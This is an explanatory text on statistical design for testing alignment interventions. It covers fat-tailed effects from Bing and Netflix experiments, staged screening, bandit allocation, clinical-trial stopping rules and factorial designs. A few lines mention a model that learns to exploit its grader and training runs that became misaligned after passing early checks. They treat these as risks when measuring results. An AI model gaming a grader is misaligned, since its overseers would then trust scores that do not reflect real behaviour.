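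*A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018), an early draft of the same work, sets out the model. A company divides a fixed number of users among tests of different ideas, whose unknown true effects are drawn from one distribution. Each test estimates an idea's effect with normally distributed error, and the variance of that error is inversely proportional to the number of users in the test. The company then adopts every idea whose expected effect, given its test result, is positive. The total benefit is the sum of the adopted ideas' effects.

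In the example above, the team adopts only one intervention. The company, however, can adopt one idea without giving up another, so a second good idea is worth as much as the first.

In this model, the value of a test is the expected benefit of being able to act on its result. If the average idea is slightly harmful, the company would adopt nothing without testing. When large effects are very rare, a small test is almost worthless, because even a good score is probably luck and won't change the decision. The company needs a lot of data on an idea before the test becomes useful, so it should concentrate its users on a few ideas. When the distribution of effects has fat tails, a small test can be valuable because it can detect a huge effect, and huge effects provide most of the total benefit. Adding users to that test would mainly help the company detect smaller effects, which add little.

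The dividing line between precision and breadth depends on the tail index α. Among large effects, the share of ideas with an effect above x is proportional to 1/x^α. Effects above 2x are therefore one eighth as common as effects above x if α is 3, and about 41% as common if α is 1.3.

Azevedo and colleagues derive the threshold with a simple argument. Suppose the company adopts only ideas that score more than 5 standard errors above the mean. Luck will almost never produce such a score, and the company will catch nearly every idea whose true effect exceeds 7 standard errors. With n users the standard error is σ/√n, where σ is the SD of a single observation. The value of the test is then roughly the sum of all effects above 7σ/√n:

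**value ∝ ∫ x · x^−(α+1) dx, from 7σ/√n upwards ∝ n^((α−1)/2)**

At α = 3, the exponent is 1, so doubling the number of users in a small test doubles its value. At α = 1.3, the exponent is 0.15, and a test with a quarter of the users has 81% of the value of a full-sized test. Four such tests are together worth more than three times as much as the full-sized one. At α = 5, the exponent is 2, and the four small tests are worth a quarter as much as the full-sized one.

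The formula applies to small tests. For very large tests, the value of more data falls quickly whatever the tails look like, because the remaining mistakes are about ideas with almost no effect. A company with few users relative to its ideas should run a few large tests if α is above 3 and test every idea if α is below 3.

### The evidence from Bing

Azevedo and colleagues estimated α from about 1,500 experiments on Microsoft's search engine Bing. The average experiment had about 20 million users and lasted 11 days. The main outcome was the share of searches in which users found what they wanted. Half of the measured changes fell within a range of 0.036%, but the largest was 1.5%. Staff valued a 1% improvement at hundreds of millions of dollars.

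The draft estimated α at 1.15, well below the threshold. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019), a later guide to the methods, uses 1.31. By the draft's estimates, a test with 1 million users captured 75% of the value of one with 20 million, and testing 20% more ideas with the same total number of users would have raised the total gain by 18.5%. *The inequality of A/B testing*, a marketing newsletter, reports that a later version of the draft put this increase at 17% and found that the best 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of the gains.

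Measuring a different outcome could reverse the advice. For two measures of long-term engagement, the draft estimated α at 4.0 and 3.8, which would favor large tests. These outcomes were much harder to change, and the α estimates for them were less certain. An alignment team might find the same contrast between a quick sycophancy test and a measure of how the model behaves over months of use.

Faulty experiments can also create false evidence of fat tails, because an analyst may mistake a few enormous but spurious effects for rare breakthroughs. Azevedo and colleagues removed experiments that showed signs of such faults and warned against applying their estimates to newer products or unrelated fields. The 2019 guide reports that studies at Facebook and eBay also found fat tails, but both are large online platforms like Bing.

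### Rare breakthroughs when only one can win

A fat-tailed distribution of true effects can favor breadth even if the team adopts only one intervention. Suppose one intervention in 20 lowers the failure rate by 10 points and the others do nothing. The true effects then have an SD of 2.2 points, close to the 2 points in the table.

| Interventions | Expected gain with a bell curve (SD 2 points) | Expected gain if 1 in 20 cuts the rate by 10 points |
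|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.1 points | 1.8 points |
| 20 | 2.7 | 5.9 |
| 60 | 2.4 | 8.4 |
| 200 | 1.8 | 6.9 |

If the team tests five interventions, probably none will be good. If it tests 20, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be good, and any with a 10-point effect will almost certainly rank first. The gain peaks between 60 and 80 interventions. Beyond that, the sample for each intervention is so small that useless ones increasingly outscore good ones by luck.

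A team that knows only the SD of its effects therefore can't be sure how many interventions to test. If the effects follow a bell curve, the team loses 0.3 points by going from 20 interventions to 60, but if breakthroughs are rare and large, it gains 2.5 points. This is a good reason to test somewhat more interventions than the bell-curve optimum when the fixed cost per arm is low.

### Adopting every good idea

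In *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024), Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues applied the same model to experiments at Netflix. They found that running many small tests can be best even when the effects follow a bell curve. With 250 million users to allocate and effects like those of one Netflix programme, the best number of tests was several orders of magnitude higher than the number Netflix ran. It was still well above Netflix's number when they added a substantial fixed cost per test.

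This is consistent with the advice to run a few large tests when the tails are thin, because that advice applies when the number of users is small enough, and Netflix had plenty. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* recommends finding the test size with the highest expected value per user, then running as many tests of that size as the budget allows. If there aren't enough ideas to use up the budget, the company should test them all and divide the users equally among them.

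*The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors* (Azevedo, Mao and colleagues, 2020) gives an exact formula for the value of one test under a bell curve, which makes it possible to apply this rule to the sycophancy example. Let μ be the average true effect, τ² the true variance and s the SD of the scores, √(τ² + noise variance). If μ is zero or negative, then:

**value of one test = (τ²/s) × φ(μs/τ²) + μ × Φ(μs/τ²)**

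φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. The calculation below assumes the team already knows the control's failure rate and the effects of adopted interventions add up.

| Average true effect | Total gain from testing 20 | From testing 60 | From testing 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7 points | 25 points | 51 points |
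| 1 point worse than the control | 4.3 | 5.7 | 3.3 |
| 2 points worse than the control | 1.1 | 0.7 | close to 0 |

If the average intervention does nothing, the total gain keeps growing as the team tests more. If the average intervention is harmful, the best number to test is finite, about 60 in the middle row and just over 20 in the last. A weak score then isn't enough to outweigh the expected harm, so very small tests lose their value.

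A failure rate that starts at 30% cannot fall by 51 percentage points, so the assumption that effects add up must fail for a long list of fixes. The assumption is more accurate at Netflix or Bing, where each change moves the outcome only a little.

When the company can adopt only one idea, Sudijono and colleagues find that the best number of tests is much smaller. Like the formula at the start of this section, their explanation is that testing too few ideas misses good ones, while testing too many worsens the winner's curse. Their printed approximation for the expected gain omits a factor of the true variance, so a team should use the formula above. The approximation also replaces the expected maximum with √(2 ln k), which gives 2.45 instead of 1.87 when k is 20.

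### Unlimited ideas and a fixed list

Schmit and colleagues (2019) studied a setting in which ideas are effectively unlimited but observations are scarce. According to *Minimizing Type 2 Errors in an Experiment-Rich Regime via Optimal Resource Allocation* (Yang, Ham and Jasin, 2026), they aimed to minimise the expected time until the first discovery. Sudijono and colleagues describe the best policy as close to running many short, low-powered tests one after another. This makes sense when new ideas are very easy to come by, because a company could try several of them in the time it would take to confirm that one idea is mediocre.

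System prompts come close to this setting, since a team can write another in minutes. Training methods with a high fixed cost don't, because dropping one early saves only the remaining test responses. The goal also differs from choosing the best intervention, since a team that stops at its first discovery may end up with a small improvement when a larger one was available.

Yang and colleagues consider the opposite situation, in which a company has a fixed list of experiments and must divide its users among them. They note that the main risk in a first screen is missing an effect large enough to matter, whereas most earlier work tries to estimate every effect accurately. Their method minimises the highest chance, across all the experiments, of missing an effect that large. If the experiments are equally noisy and have the same smallest worthwhile effect, the best division is equal. This criterion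 can also limit how many interventions a team tests. If the team wants an 80% chance of detecting any given 10-point effect, the earlier calculation allows about 35 interventions without a correction. The expected-gain formula might give a higher number, because missing a good intervention reduces the expected gain less if another good one is likely to be selected.

Companies that choose between two versions of a product face a simpler form of this problem. *Test & Roll* (2018) sets the sample size to maximise total profit, including the profit lost during the test on customers who see the worse version. In its three marketing applications, the best sample sizes were much smaller than a conventional significance test would require. Grading test prompts doesn't expose customers to a worse version, so those sample sizes don't carry over to alignment teams. But a team can choose sensibly between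 two similar fixes with much less data than it would need to prove which is better.

### How far this applies to alignment

None of these papers measures the distribution of effects among alignment interventions, and large effects could be either more or less common than at Bing. Azevedo and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that newer, less tested products have more ideas with significant effects. A team working on a failure that nobody has tried to fix may be in that position, while a team that already uses a good standard recipe may find only small improvements. The failure rate also limits how large an effect can be, since no intervention can lower a 30% rate by more than 30 points, but some effects can still be many times larger than the typical one.

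The team needs to check apparent breakthroughs before counting them as evidence of fat tails. A model that contradicts every user would score perfectly on prompts where the user is wrong, and so might a model that has learned to exploit the grader. These cases correspond to Bing's faulty experiments.

Testing many interventions is less useful when they are near-duplicates. Suppose 20 interventions are variants of one idea, and their true effects have an SD of 2 points and a correlation of 0.75. Three quarters of the variance is common to all the variants, so choosing among them can exploit only the remaining quarter, which has an SD of 1 point. The expected gain over the average variant is then 0.9 points, compared with 2.7 if the effects were uncorrelated. The multi-day flu messages in the previous section may have been near-duplicates.

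A team can therefore gain more by making its list more varied than by making it longer. With 20 interventions, raising the SD from 2 points to 4 increases the expected gain from 2.7 points to 6.8. The more varied list would produce a better winner even if its average intervention were 4 points worse. This supports including some unusual ideas that will probably fail, as long as the team can tolerate failures during testing.

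The formulas also assume that the sixtieth idea is as good as the fifth. Many teams test their favorites first, and Sudijono and colleagues acknowledge that average quality may fall as a company tests more. Whether it falls depends on how well people can predict which ideas will succeed. In some areas at Bing, staff discarded about 20% of ideas after preliminary tests. According to the 2018 draft, those tests seemed to predict the real experiments' results poorly, so the discarded ideas were probably about as good as the others. An alignment team can check its judgement by ranking its ideas before testing them and comparing that ranking with the results.

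Which model applies depends on whether the team can combine interventions. A team can add a system prompt to a model trained on new data, but it may be unable to use two training recipes that change the same step. Compatible interventions may also overlap in their effects. If three interventions each remove a fifth of the remaining sycophantic answers, the failure rate falls from 30% to 15.4%, whereas adding their separate effects would suggest 12%. If only some of the interventions are compatible, the best number to test lies between the best number when adopting one and the best number when adopting all, and the team would still have to test the combination.

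The harm from adopting a bad intervention matters too. In both the Bing and Netflix models, a loss counts as much as a gain of equal size, which leads to lenient standards for adoption. In an example with the fat-tailed Bing estimates, the 2019 guide recommends adopting any idea that scores at least 0.47 standard errors above zero if adoption is free, or at least 2.39 if adoption costs as much as a 0.01% gain in quality is worth. For the Netflix programme, Sudijono and colleagues calculate that the usual 5% standard would be right only for a company that weighted losses about 60 times more than gains or had unusually high adoption costs.

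An alignment team may have good reason to weight losses heavily, because a fix that looks harmless on sycophancy could damage behaviour that the test doesn't cover. This makes very long lists less attractive. If intervention effects have a mean of zero and an SD of 2 points, the top-scoring intervention has about a 7% chance of making sycophancy worse when five are tested, 4% with 20, 8% with 60 and 18% with 200. A list of five may contain nothing good, while testing 200 makes the measurements too noisy to identify the good interventions.

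### Estimating the spread from past results

A team that has tested similar interventions before can estimate the variance of the true effects from their scores, using the subtraction described in the previous section. Suppose that 15 earlier interventions had scores with an SD of 3 points and a standard error of 2 points each. The variance of the true effects is then about 9 − 4 = 5, so their SD is about 2.2 points. With only 15 results, an error of one standard deviation either way would put that SD at 1.3 or 2.9 points. Between these limits, the best number of interventions to test ranges from about 13 to just over 30, and testing 20 gives nearly the best gain throughout.

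The 2019 guide also describes experiment splitting, a method proposed by Coey and Cunningham. It randomly divides the data from each past test in two, estimates the effect separately in each half, and uses one estimate to predict the other. Because the chance errors in the two halves are independent, the covariance between the estimates across tests estimates the variance of the true effects. In an alignment test, the team must make sure the halves are independent. If both come from the same training run, the seed affects both, and the team will mistake the seed's effect for a real difference between methods. The team should use different runs and different items in each half, and keep items from the same source in the same half. Each half also needs its own control responses, because a shared control would create the same problem.

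The past results must include interventions that didn't work, since significant or published results alone usually overstate the average effect and may misstate how much effects vary. The team should also prefer results for the same failure and a similar starting model, since interventions have less room to differ in effect when the failure is already well controlled.

Estimating the tails takes far more data. Azevedo and colleagues plotted the rank of each effect against its size on logarithmic scales, where a fat tail forms a straight line with a slope of −α. They had about 1,500 Bing experiments but calculated the slope from only the 30 largest effects, and they called the result rough. Their main estimates came from fitting a Student's t-distribution, a bell-shaped curve with adjustable tails. A team with 15 past results can't tell a fat tail from one lucky score. Chen and colleagues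 scored 1,601 training methods, a sample similar in size to the Bing one.

### Choosing a number without past results

A team with no earlier data can choose the number of interventions from a rough guess at the SD of their effects, because the expected gain is not very sensitive to that number. Suppose it guesses an SD of 2 points and so tests 20 interventions. If the true SD is 1 point, it gains 0.88 points instead of the best possible 0.93. If the true SD is 4 points, it gains 6.8 instead of 7.2. The team loses only 5% or 6% of the gain when its guess is wrong by a factor of two in either direction, provided that the effects roughly follow a bell curve.

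Sudijono and colleagues also offer a rule that needs no estimate of the spread. To limit the largest expected loss from wrong decisions, a company should divide its users equally among all its ideas and adopt every idea with a positive score. This rule assumes that tests have no fixed cost and that the company can adopt any number of ideas. It gives little guidance to a team that can adopt only one idea, and it would be reckless for a team that worries about hidden harm.

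The first experiment can also provide the missing estimate of the true variance. According to a calculation in the same paper, this estimate is most precise when the number of arms is about true variance × total responses/variance of one response. In the example this is 4 × 12,000/2,100, or about 23, which is close to the best number for choosing a winner. A team that tests about 20 varied interventions in its first round therefore gets a good candidate and also learns how many interventions to test next.

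## Screening in stages and shifting the budget as results arrive

In the designs so far, the team decides how many responses each intervention gets before collecting any. It can also work in stages, dropping the weakest interventions after each stage and giving their share of the budget to the rest. Every intervention then gets a rough measurement, but only those that remain get a precise one, so the team doesn't have to choose between breadth and precision for the whole experiment.

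### One plan for 12,000 responses

The plan below starts with 20 interventions, about the best number for this budget, and spends a third of the responses at each stage.

| Stage | Arms | New responses per arm | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | 20 interventions | 200 | 3.2 points per arm |
| Second round | Best 5 | 800 | 1.45 points per arm, using all 1,000 responses |
| Confirmation | Winner and control | 2,000 | 1.45 points for the difference |

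Suppose the true effects again have a standard deviation (SD) of 2 points. The first two stages use 8,000 responses and select an intervention that is on average about 2.8 points better than the average candidate. Splitting 8,000 responses equally among the candidates would give 2.5 points, and splitting all 12,000 equally would give 2.7. Staging therefore finds a slightly better intervention with two thirds of the budget and leaves 4,000 responses for confirmation.

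Those 4,000 are too few to confirm the winner reliably. If it truly beats the control by 2.7 points, the confirmation has only about 46% power, because the measured difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors (1.96 × 1.45, or 2.8 points) to be significant.

Moving responses from the search to the confirmation doesn't help. To detect 2.7 points with 80% power, the team needs about 4,500 responses in each arm, which leaves 3,000 for the search. A search that splits 3,000 responses equally finds an intervention only about 1.9 points better than average, even with the best number of arms. The larger confirmation would detect that gain a little less than half the time. Keeping the original search and adding the larger confirmation would take about 17,000 responses.

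Giving the winner and the control the same items raises the power from 46% to about 60% without using more of the budget, assuming the same correlation of 0.9 as earlier. A one-sided test at the 5% level would raise it to about 72%, but would double the risk of calling a useless intervention an improvement. The problem mostly disappears if the interventions differ more. If their true effects had an SD of 4 points, the winner would typically be about 7 points better than average, and the confirmation would almost always detect it.

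### Rules for dropping arms

The cut from 20 arms to five was arbitrary. *Successive halving*, a standard rule, divides the budget equally among several phases. In each phase, the team splits its responses equally among the surviving arms, then drops the worse half. With 20 arms and 8,000 responses for the search, this takes five phases of 1,600 responses each.

| Phase | Surviving arms | New responses per arm | Standard error per arm, using all responses so far |
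|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 80 | 5.1 points |
| 2 | 10 | 160 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 5 | 320 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 3 | 533 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2 | 800 | 1.1 |

The first cut relies on very noisy scores, but an intervention only has to finish in the top half to survive it. The truly best of the 20 interventions, which is on average 3.7 points better than the mean, has about a one in four chance of being dropped at this stage.

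*Successive rejects* removes one arm at a time. With 20 arms and 8,000 responses, the standard schedule drops the first arm once every arm has about 129 responses, and the last two arms end with about 1,290 each.

Both rules assume that a response costs the same in every arm. An intervention that makes the model reason at length may cost three times as much per response as a short system prompt. Li and Cheung (2026), in *Learning with a Budget*, adapt successive halving to this case by limiting spending in each phase, so that expensive arms can't use up the money for later phases. In their review of related work, they also note that some methods rank the next test by its expected improvement per dollar, which can steer the search towards cheap options and perform worse when the best option is expensive.

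### Finding the best arm on a fixed budget

Successive halving and successive rejects come from research on *best-arm identification*, part of the theory of multi-armed bandits (named after slot machines with unknown payouts). In the *fixed-budget* version, which matches the running example, the team has a set number of responses and tries to minimise its chance of picking the wrong arm. In the *fixed-confidence* version, the team sets an acceptable chance of error and tries to reach that level with as few responses as possible.

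The task's difficulty depends mainly on the gaps between the best arm and its rivals. A common measure, which Harding and Kandasamy use, is the sum of 1/gap² over all the rivals. If 19 rivals are each 10 points behind, the sum is 0.19. If they are each 2 points behind, it is 4.75, and the team needs roughly 25 times as many responses for the same chance of error.

By this standard, the team can't expect to identify the best of its 20 interventions. The best and second-best differ by 0.9 points on average, and a test with 80% power to separate them would take about 39,000 responses per arm. Harding and Kandasamy's algorithm avoids collecting that many responses for a near-tie. It drops an arm once the arm's confidence interval shows it is worse, but also caps the number of responses per arm, based on their cost. The cap rises as other arms drop out. If several arms are left when they reach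 the cap, the algorithm picks the one with the highest score.

*Optimal computing budget allocation*, a method from research on simulation, adjusts the number of responses continuously instead of dropping arms. Each rival's share is proportional to:

**variance of one response / (gap to the leader)²**

If all arms have the same variance, the leader should get a number of responses equal to the square root of the sum of the squares of the rivals' numbers. Suppose three rivals are 1, 2 and 4 points behind the leader, and the team has 3,750 responses to allocate. The rivals should get about 1,600, 400 and 100, and the leader about 1,650.

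The team doesn't know the gaps, so it has to estimate them from a first equal round, allocate a batch by the formula, update the estimates and repeat. Li and Cheung note that theorems about such methods often concern very large budgets. With 200 responses per arm, an estimated gap has a standard error of 4.6 points, so the first allocation could be badly wrong. The formula also assigns more responses to near-ties, so in this example the team spends most of its budget on separating two arms, even though choosing the wrong one would lower the result by only one point.

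### Multi-arm multi-stage trials

Medical researchers use a similar design, but they usually need to make a claim about the results as well as choose a treatment. In a *multi-arm multi-stage trial*, several treatments share one control group from the start. At planned interim analyses, researchers compare each treatment with the control, drop any that looks too weak (stopping for *futility*), and may end the trial early if one is clearly better (stopping for *efficacy*).

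Suppose the team tests five interventions and a control, and after 1,000 responses per arm drops any intervention with an estimated improvement of less than 2 points. The team then has an 84% chance of dropping an intervention with no effect and a 7% chance of dropping one with a true 5-point effect. If it drops three interventions, the other two and the control share the remaining 6,000 responses and finish with 3,000 each. The standard error of each effect is then 1.2 points, compared with 1.45 if the team had kept all five.

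The efficacy threshold must account for the extra look. For a single comparison with two equally spaced looks, the popular O'Brien-Fleming rule requires the estimated improvement to exceed 2.80 standard errors at the first look and 1.98 at the second. In the example, the team would stop at the halfway point only if the estimated improvement were at least 5.7 points. The final threshold is almost the usual 1.96, so the early look reduces power very little. The Pocock rule uses 2.18 at both looks, which makes early stopping easier but the final test harder to pass. With five interventions, all these thresholds must be stricter.

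Researchers can include the early data in the final analysis because they fix the rules in advance and calculate the thresholds for the whole procedure. The three-stage plan above doesn't allow this, since it has no control until the end and picks its winner by score. The team also can't find out whether its candidates beat the control until two thirds of the budget is gone. Adding a control to the second round would take 1,000 responses and let the team find out earlier.

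Some trials drop treatments based on a quick outcome, such as tumour growth, and judge the remaining treatments on a slower one, such as patient survival. An alignment team could likewise screen interventions with a cheap automatic grader and confirm the results with an expensive one, if interventions that do well on the first tend to do well on the second.

### Adaptive assignment in the megastudies

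Bowen and colleagues simulated how the gym experiment and the two flu-message experiments would have gone with adaptive assignment. They used shrunken estimates as the true effects, because the raw results would have exaggerated the differences between treatments. They compared equal assignment with successive rejects and *exploration sampling*, which gives each treatment a share of new participants proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the current probability that the treatment is the best. This favors treatments when it is most uncertain whether they are the best.

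The table shows how much the two adaptive methods increase the chosen treatment's true lead over the average treatment, compared with equal assignment. Each range covers both methods.

| Experiment | 10,000 participants | 50,000 participants | 100,000 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 flu messages | 26–27% | 17–19% | 11% |
| 22 Walmart flu messages | 46–47% | 24–27% | 20–22% |
| Gym programmes | 50–59% | 19–20% | 12% |

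Alternatively, researchers could get similar results with half as many participants. The two adaptive methods performed about equally well, so a team loses little by using the simpler one.

The absolute gains are less impressive than these percentages. For the 19 flu messages with 50,000 participants, adaptive assignment would have led to two or three more vaccinations per thousand people. It would have raised the chance of picking the best message by 14 percentage points, from about a third to just under a half, so the team would probably still have missed the best one.

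Bowen and colleagues also ran a real experiment with 1,500 online workers, who scored points by pressing two keys alternately. One of the 60 treatments paid a cent for every 100 points, and the other 59 paid nothing for performance. They estimated that assigning workers equally across treatments would have had only a 55% chance of identifying the paid one. To estimate its effect with an interval as short as the adaptive design's, equal assignment would have needed four times as many people or only ten treatments. Adaptive methods suit this setting unusually well because one treatment was far better than the rest. They would help much less in comparing twenty similar system prompts.

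### Tests on language models

Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, replayed 37 translation contests in which people had scored every model on every item. The contests averaged 15 models and 570 items. They scored each allocation method on how well it reproduced the full ranking from part of the data, with most weight on the top places and 1 as a perfect score. Equal allocation averaged 0.924. A rule that samples each model with probability proportional to 1/rank averaged 0.951, the same as a method given the true ranking before each step. With 20 arms and 8,000 responses, that rule would give the current leader about 2,200 responses and the last arm about 110.

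Screening in stages can lose its advantage when the budget is small. Xue, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Multi-Objective Bandits*, tried to identify every configuration (a combination of model and settings) that no other configuration beats on both accuracy and speed. With the largest budget, their method, which eliminates configurations in stages, failed 0.4% of the time on maths problems, compared with 2.6% for equal allocation. On questions about everyday physics, it failed 15% of the time, compared with 27%. With the smallest budgets, equal allocation was competitive because it didn't eliminate configurations based on noisy early results. Nearly all of the improvement came from eliminating in stages, since a version that ignored differences in cost still failed only 0.6% and 16% of the time, although costs varied little in this test.

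Bowen and colleagues found the largest percentage gains at their smallest sample size, which seems to contradict this, but they measured the quality of the chosen treatment, while Xue and colleagues counted any mistake in the whole set as a failure. The smallest simulated sample in Bowen and colleagues' study also had hundreds of people per treatment. A team with only 20 or 30 responses per arm should probably collect more before dropping any arms.

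Savings are much larger when the baseline is exhaustive testing. Xie, He and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices*, calculate an index for each configuration. The index is how high the best alternative would have to score before further tests of that configuration were no longer worth their cost. It is high for configurations that look promising, have uncertain scores or are cheap to test. The method tests the configuration with the highest index and stops when that configuration has already been tested on every item.

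On stored responses, this method often found a configuration almost as good as the best using 1% to 2% of the evaluations needed to test every configuration on every item. It typically stopped after 1% to 10% of them. On a maths benchmark with 122 configurations and 1,000 items, 1% is an average of ten items per configuration.

An alignment team is unlikely to save 98% of its budget. A team with 12,000 responses wouldn't have planned to run every intervention on every item, and configurations built on different models probably differ more than variants of one fix. Xie and colleagues also chose the method's settings using the same benchmarks they tested it on, and the version that usually performed better took its starting assumptions from those benchmarks' average scores. On two of the benchmarks, a simpler bandit method did about as well when all tests cost the same.

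The same caution applies to adaptive stopping within one arm. Pilditch tested his stopping software in nine settings, each with 200 items and ten repeats per item, and it cut 57% to 97% of the planned responses. Ten repeats is a generous baseline for measuring those savings, since repeats add less information than new items. Scores from the shortened runs differed from the full ones by up to 2.2 points, which is acceptable for describing a model's performance but nearly as large as the 2.7-point gain in the example. The software is designed to stop later when the measured rate is below 1%, because a few more responses might reveal a rare event.

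Adaptive methods can also choose which prompts to repeat. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many prompts in a benchmark produce the desired behaviour with at least a given probability. Compared with repeating every prompt equally often, its method needed 43% to 44% fewer responses on two agent benchmarks and over 50% fewer on a test of conversation. It saved little on a set of 100 harmful requests, because the model treated nearly all of them the same way. Many safety tests give similarly uniform results once an intervention works, which leaves no group of uncertain prompts to concentrate on.

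### Good arms lost to noise

In the three-stage plan, the truly best intervention has roughly a 35% chance of missing the top five after 200 responses. The average loss is moderate because the intervention that replaces it is often nearly as good. If one intervention has a 10-point effect and the other 19 have none, the chance of dropping it is about 1%. With a 5-point effect, the chance is about 20%.

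A team can reduce this risk by keeping more arms after the first stage, where the scores are noisiest. It can also decide, before seeing the scores, to keep any arm that it has a strong reason to expect will work, even if that arm scores poorly. The opposite mistake is to adopt an arm that leads after only a few responses. Xie and colleagues guard against this by subtracting one standard deviation of uncertainty from each estimate before recommending a configuration, which penalises configurations with little data.

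### Biased estimates after adaptive sampling

Adaptive sampling distorts the scores of both the surviving and the dropped interventions. After the 200-response screen, the top five appear on average 4.6 points better than the mean of all 20, but are truly 1.3 points better. Another 800 responses each reduce the effect of luck, and the five then appear 1.9 points better. The 15 dropped interventions appear 1.5 points worse than the mean but are truly 0.4 points worse, and they get no further responses to correct the error. The measured gap between the two groups is therefore 3.5 points, while the true gap is 1.7. A research group that wants to know which kinds of intervention work could draw the wrong conclusion from such data.

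The final choice among the five adds to the winner's curse. The winner's combined score is about 4.3 points above average, while its true lead is 2.8. Pooling the 1,000 search responses with the 2,000 confirmation responses would still overstate the lead by about 0.5 points, so the plan uses only fresh responses to estimate the final effect. The team should report that estimate whether or not it is significant, because at 46% power, the estimates that reach significance average about 3.9 points when the true gain is 2.7.

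### Repeated looks at the data

If a team checks its results as they arrive and stops at the first significant difference, each extra check raises the risk of a false positive. For an intervention that does nothing, testing at the 5% level carries an 8% risk with two equally spaced checks, 14% with five and 19% with ten. Kher and colleagues point out that standard confidence intervals assume a sample size fixed in advance. The simplest remedy is to fix the sample size of the confirmation beforehand and analyse the results once. A team that wants the option to stop early can use the stopping thresholds from clinical trials.

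Bayesian methods avoid this problem when their starting assumptions match the true spread of effects, though they are often presented as free of it altogether. In that case, 95% of the claims given a 95% probability will be true, however often the team looked. Pilditch cites the *stopping rule principle*, which holds that a Bayesian conclusion depends on the data and the starting assumptions but not on the reason for stopping. But a team that treats every effect size as equally likely and stops once an improvement is 97.5% probable is in practice repeating a significance test, and will report false improvements just as often.

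Stopping when an interval is narrow enough is safer, because the team isn't waiting for a favorable result. But the interval may still understate the uncertainty. In one of Pilditch's simulations, nominal 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time. He attributes this to the limited sample size, so the same caution would apply without early stopping.

### Arms that answered different prompts

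Arms with more responses have usually answered more items, so comparing overall failure rates across arms is unfair if the later items are harder. Suppose the first 200 items have a failure rate 5 points lower than the next 800. An arm dropped after the screen would appear 4 points better than an equally good finalist that answered all 1,000.

When Zouhar and colleagues put the easiest items first, successive rejects fell to 0.749 on their ranking measure, while equal allocation scored 0.873. Equal allocation was less vulnerable because every model still answered the same items. They then filled in the missing scores by estimating each one as the sum of the model's quality and the item's difficulty, which raised successive rejects to 0.912.

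A team can avoid most of the problem by shuffling its items once and giving them to every arm in that order. Any two arms then share all the items answered by the arm that stopped earlier, so the team can compare them on those items alone. This also keeps the extra precision that comes from pairing.

### When each arm needs a training run

Dropping an arm early saves the cost of its remaining responses, but not the cost of the training run that produced it. If the team is comparing 20 system prompts, which need no training, staging lets it redirect nearly the whole budget. With 20 training methods at $100 a run, the team spends $2,000 before it grades anything, and all 12,000 responses add only $120. Staging the responses then makes little difference to the total cost, and the team would do better to start with fewer methods.

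The team can, however, stage the training runs. Suppose the run-to-run SD is 3 points, as before, and the team trains each of the 20 methods once for the screen. Each score has a standard error of 4.4 points instead of 3.2. Collecting 800 more responses from each of the five finalists' existing models lowers the error only to 3.3, because more responses from the same model don't reduce the variation between training runs. Training each finalist four more times and collecting 200 responses from each new model lowers it to 2.0. Those 20 extra runs cost $25 at the earlier price of $1.25 per run, but $2,000 at $100 per run.

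If the claim is about the method, the confirmation also needs new training runs. Dividing the winner's 2,000 responses among ten newly trained models lowers the power to detect a 2.7-point gain over the fixed control from 46% to about 34%. With one new model, the power would be about 12%.

Time also limits the number of stages. A team can write a new system prompt and test it the same day, but if a method takes a week to train, starting it halfway through a two-week evaluation leaves no time to test it. The team may have to start all its runs at once, before it has any results to help it choose which methods to try.

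A team can also apply successive halving to training time. It trains every method briefly, tests the unfinished models and continues training only the better half. This saves money on the weak methods, but it assumes that early results predict final ones, which is doubtful for side effects that appear late in training. Some runs in Schreiber and Goldstein's study that later became misaligned would have passed an early enough check.

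## Getting several comparisons from the same runs

When every arm needs its own training run, dropping weak arms early saves little money. A team can instead plan its arms so that each run contributes to several comparisons. It can test interventions in combination, or compare many interventions with one large control.

### Switching components on and off

A *factorial design* tests interventions in combination, with each one either on or off. Suppose the team has three interventions: a change to the training data (A), a system prompt (B) and a change to the reward used in training (C). There are eight combinations, or *cells*, from all off to all on. With 12,000 responses, each cell gets 1,500.

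To estimate the effect of A, the team compares the four cells that have A on to the four that have A off. Each group has B on in half its cells and C on in half its cells, so their own effects cancel. The difference between the groups is the *main effect* of A, meaning its effect averaged over the settings of B and C. With 6,000 responses in each group, its standard error is √(2 × 2,100/6,000), or 0.84 points, the same as if the team had spent the whole budget on A alone. The same 12,000 responses also give the main effects of B and C with equal precision.

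Testing each component alone against a control would instead require four arms of 3,000 responses, and each effect would have a standard error of 1.18 points. Matching the factorial design's precision this way would take 24,000 responses.

The factorial also averages over training runs. Suppose all three components are changes to the team's standard training recipe, so every cell needs its own run, and the run-to-run SD is still 3 points. Each main effect then compares the average of four runs with the average of the other four, and its standard error is 2.3 points. Testing each change separately would give a standard error of 4.4 points with one run per arm, or 3.2 points with two runs per arm, which also takes eight runs in total. Without a factorial, many teams would rely on one run. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), which examines adding alignment material partway through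 training, bases most of its results on a single model because extra tests cost less than retraining.

Psychotherapy researchers use factorial designs for the same reason. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* describes IMPROVE-2, a trial that tested components of a depression treatment. The trial needed 632 participants to detect a small effect of any component with 80% power. Seven separate trials of that size would have needed about 4,400. IMPROVE-2 used a 10% significance level instead of 5% to avoid discarding useful components too early.

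A factorial design works only if the components can operate together, although the team can treat incompatible ones as alternative settings of one component. The number of cells doubles with each added component, so five components give 32 cells and ten give 1,024.

### Measuring an interaction

Two components *interact* if one changes the effect of the other. Suppose the failure rate is 30% with neither A nor B, 24% with A, 25% with B and 23% with both. A lowers the rate by 6 points without B but by only 2 points with it. A's main effect is the average of these two reductions, 4 points, and the interaction is the difference between them, also 4 points.

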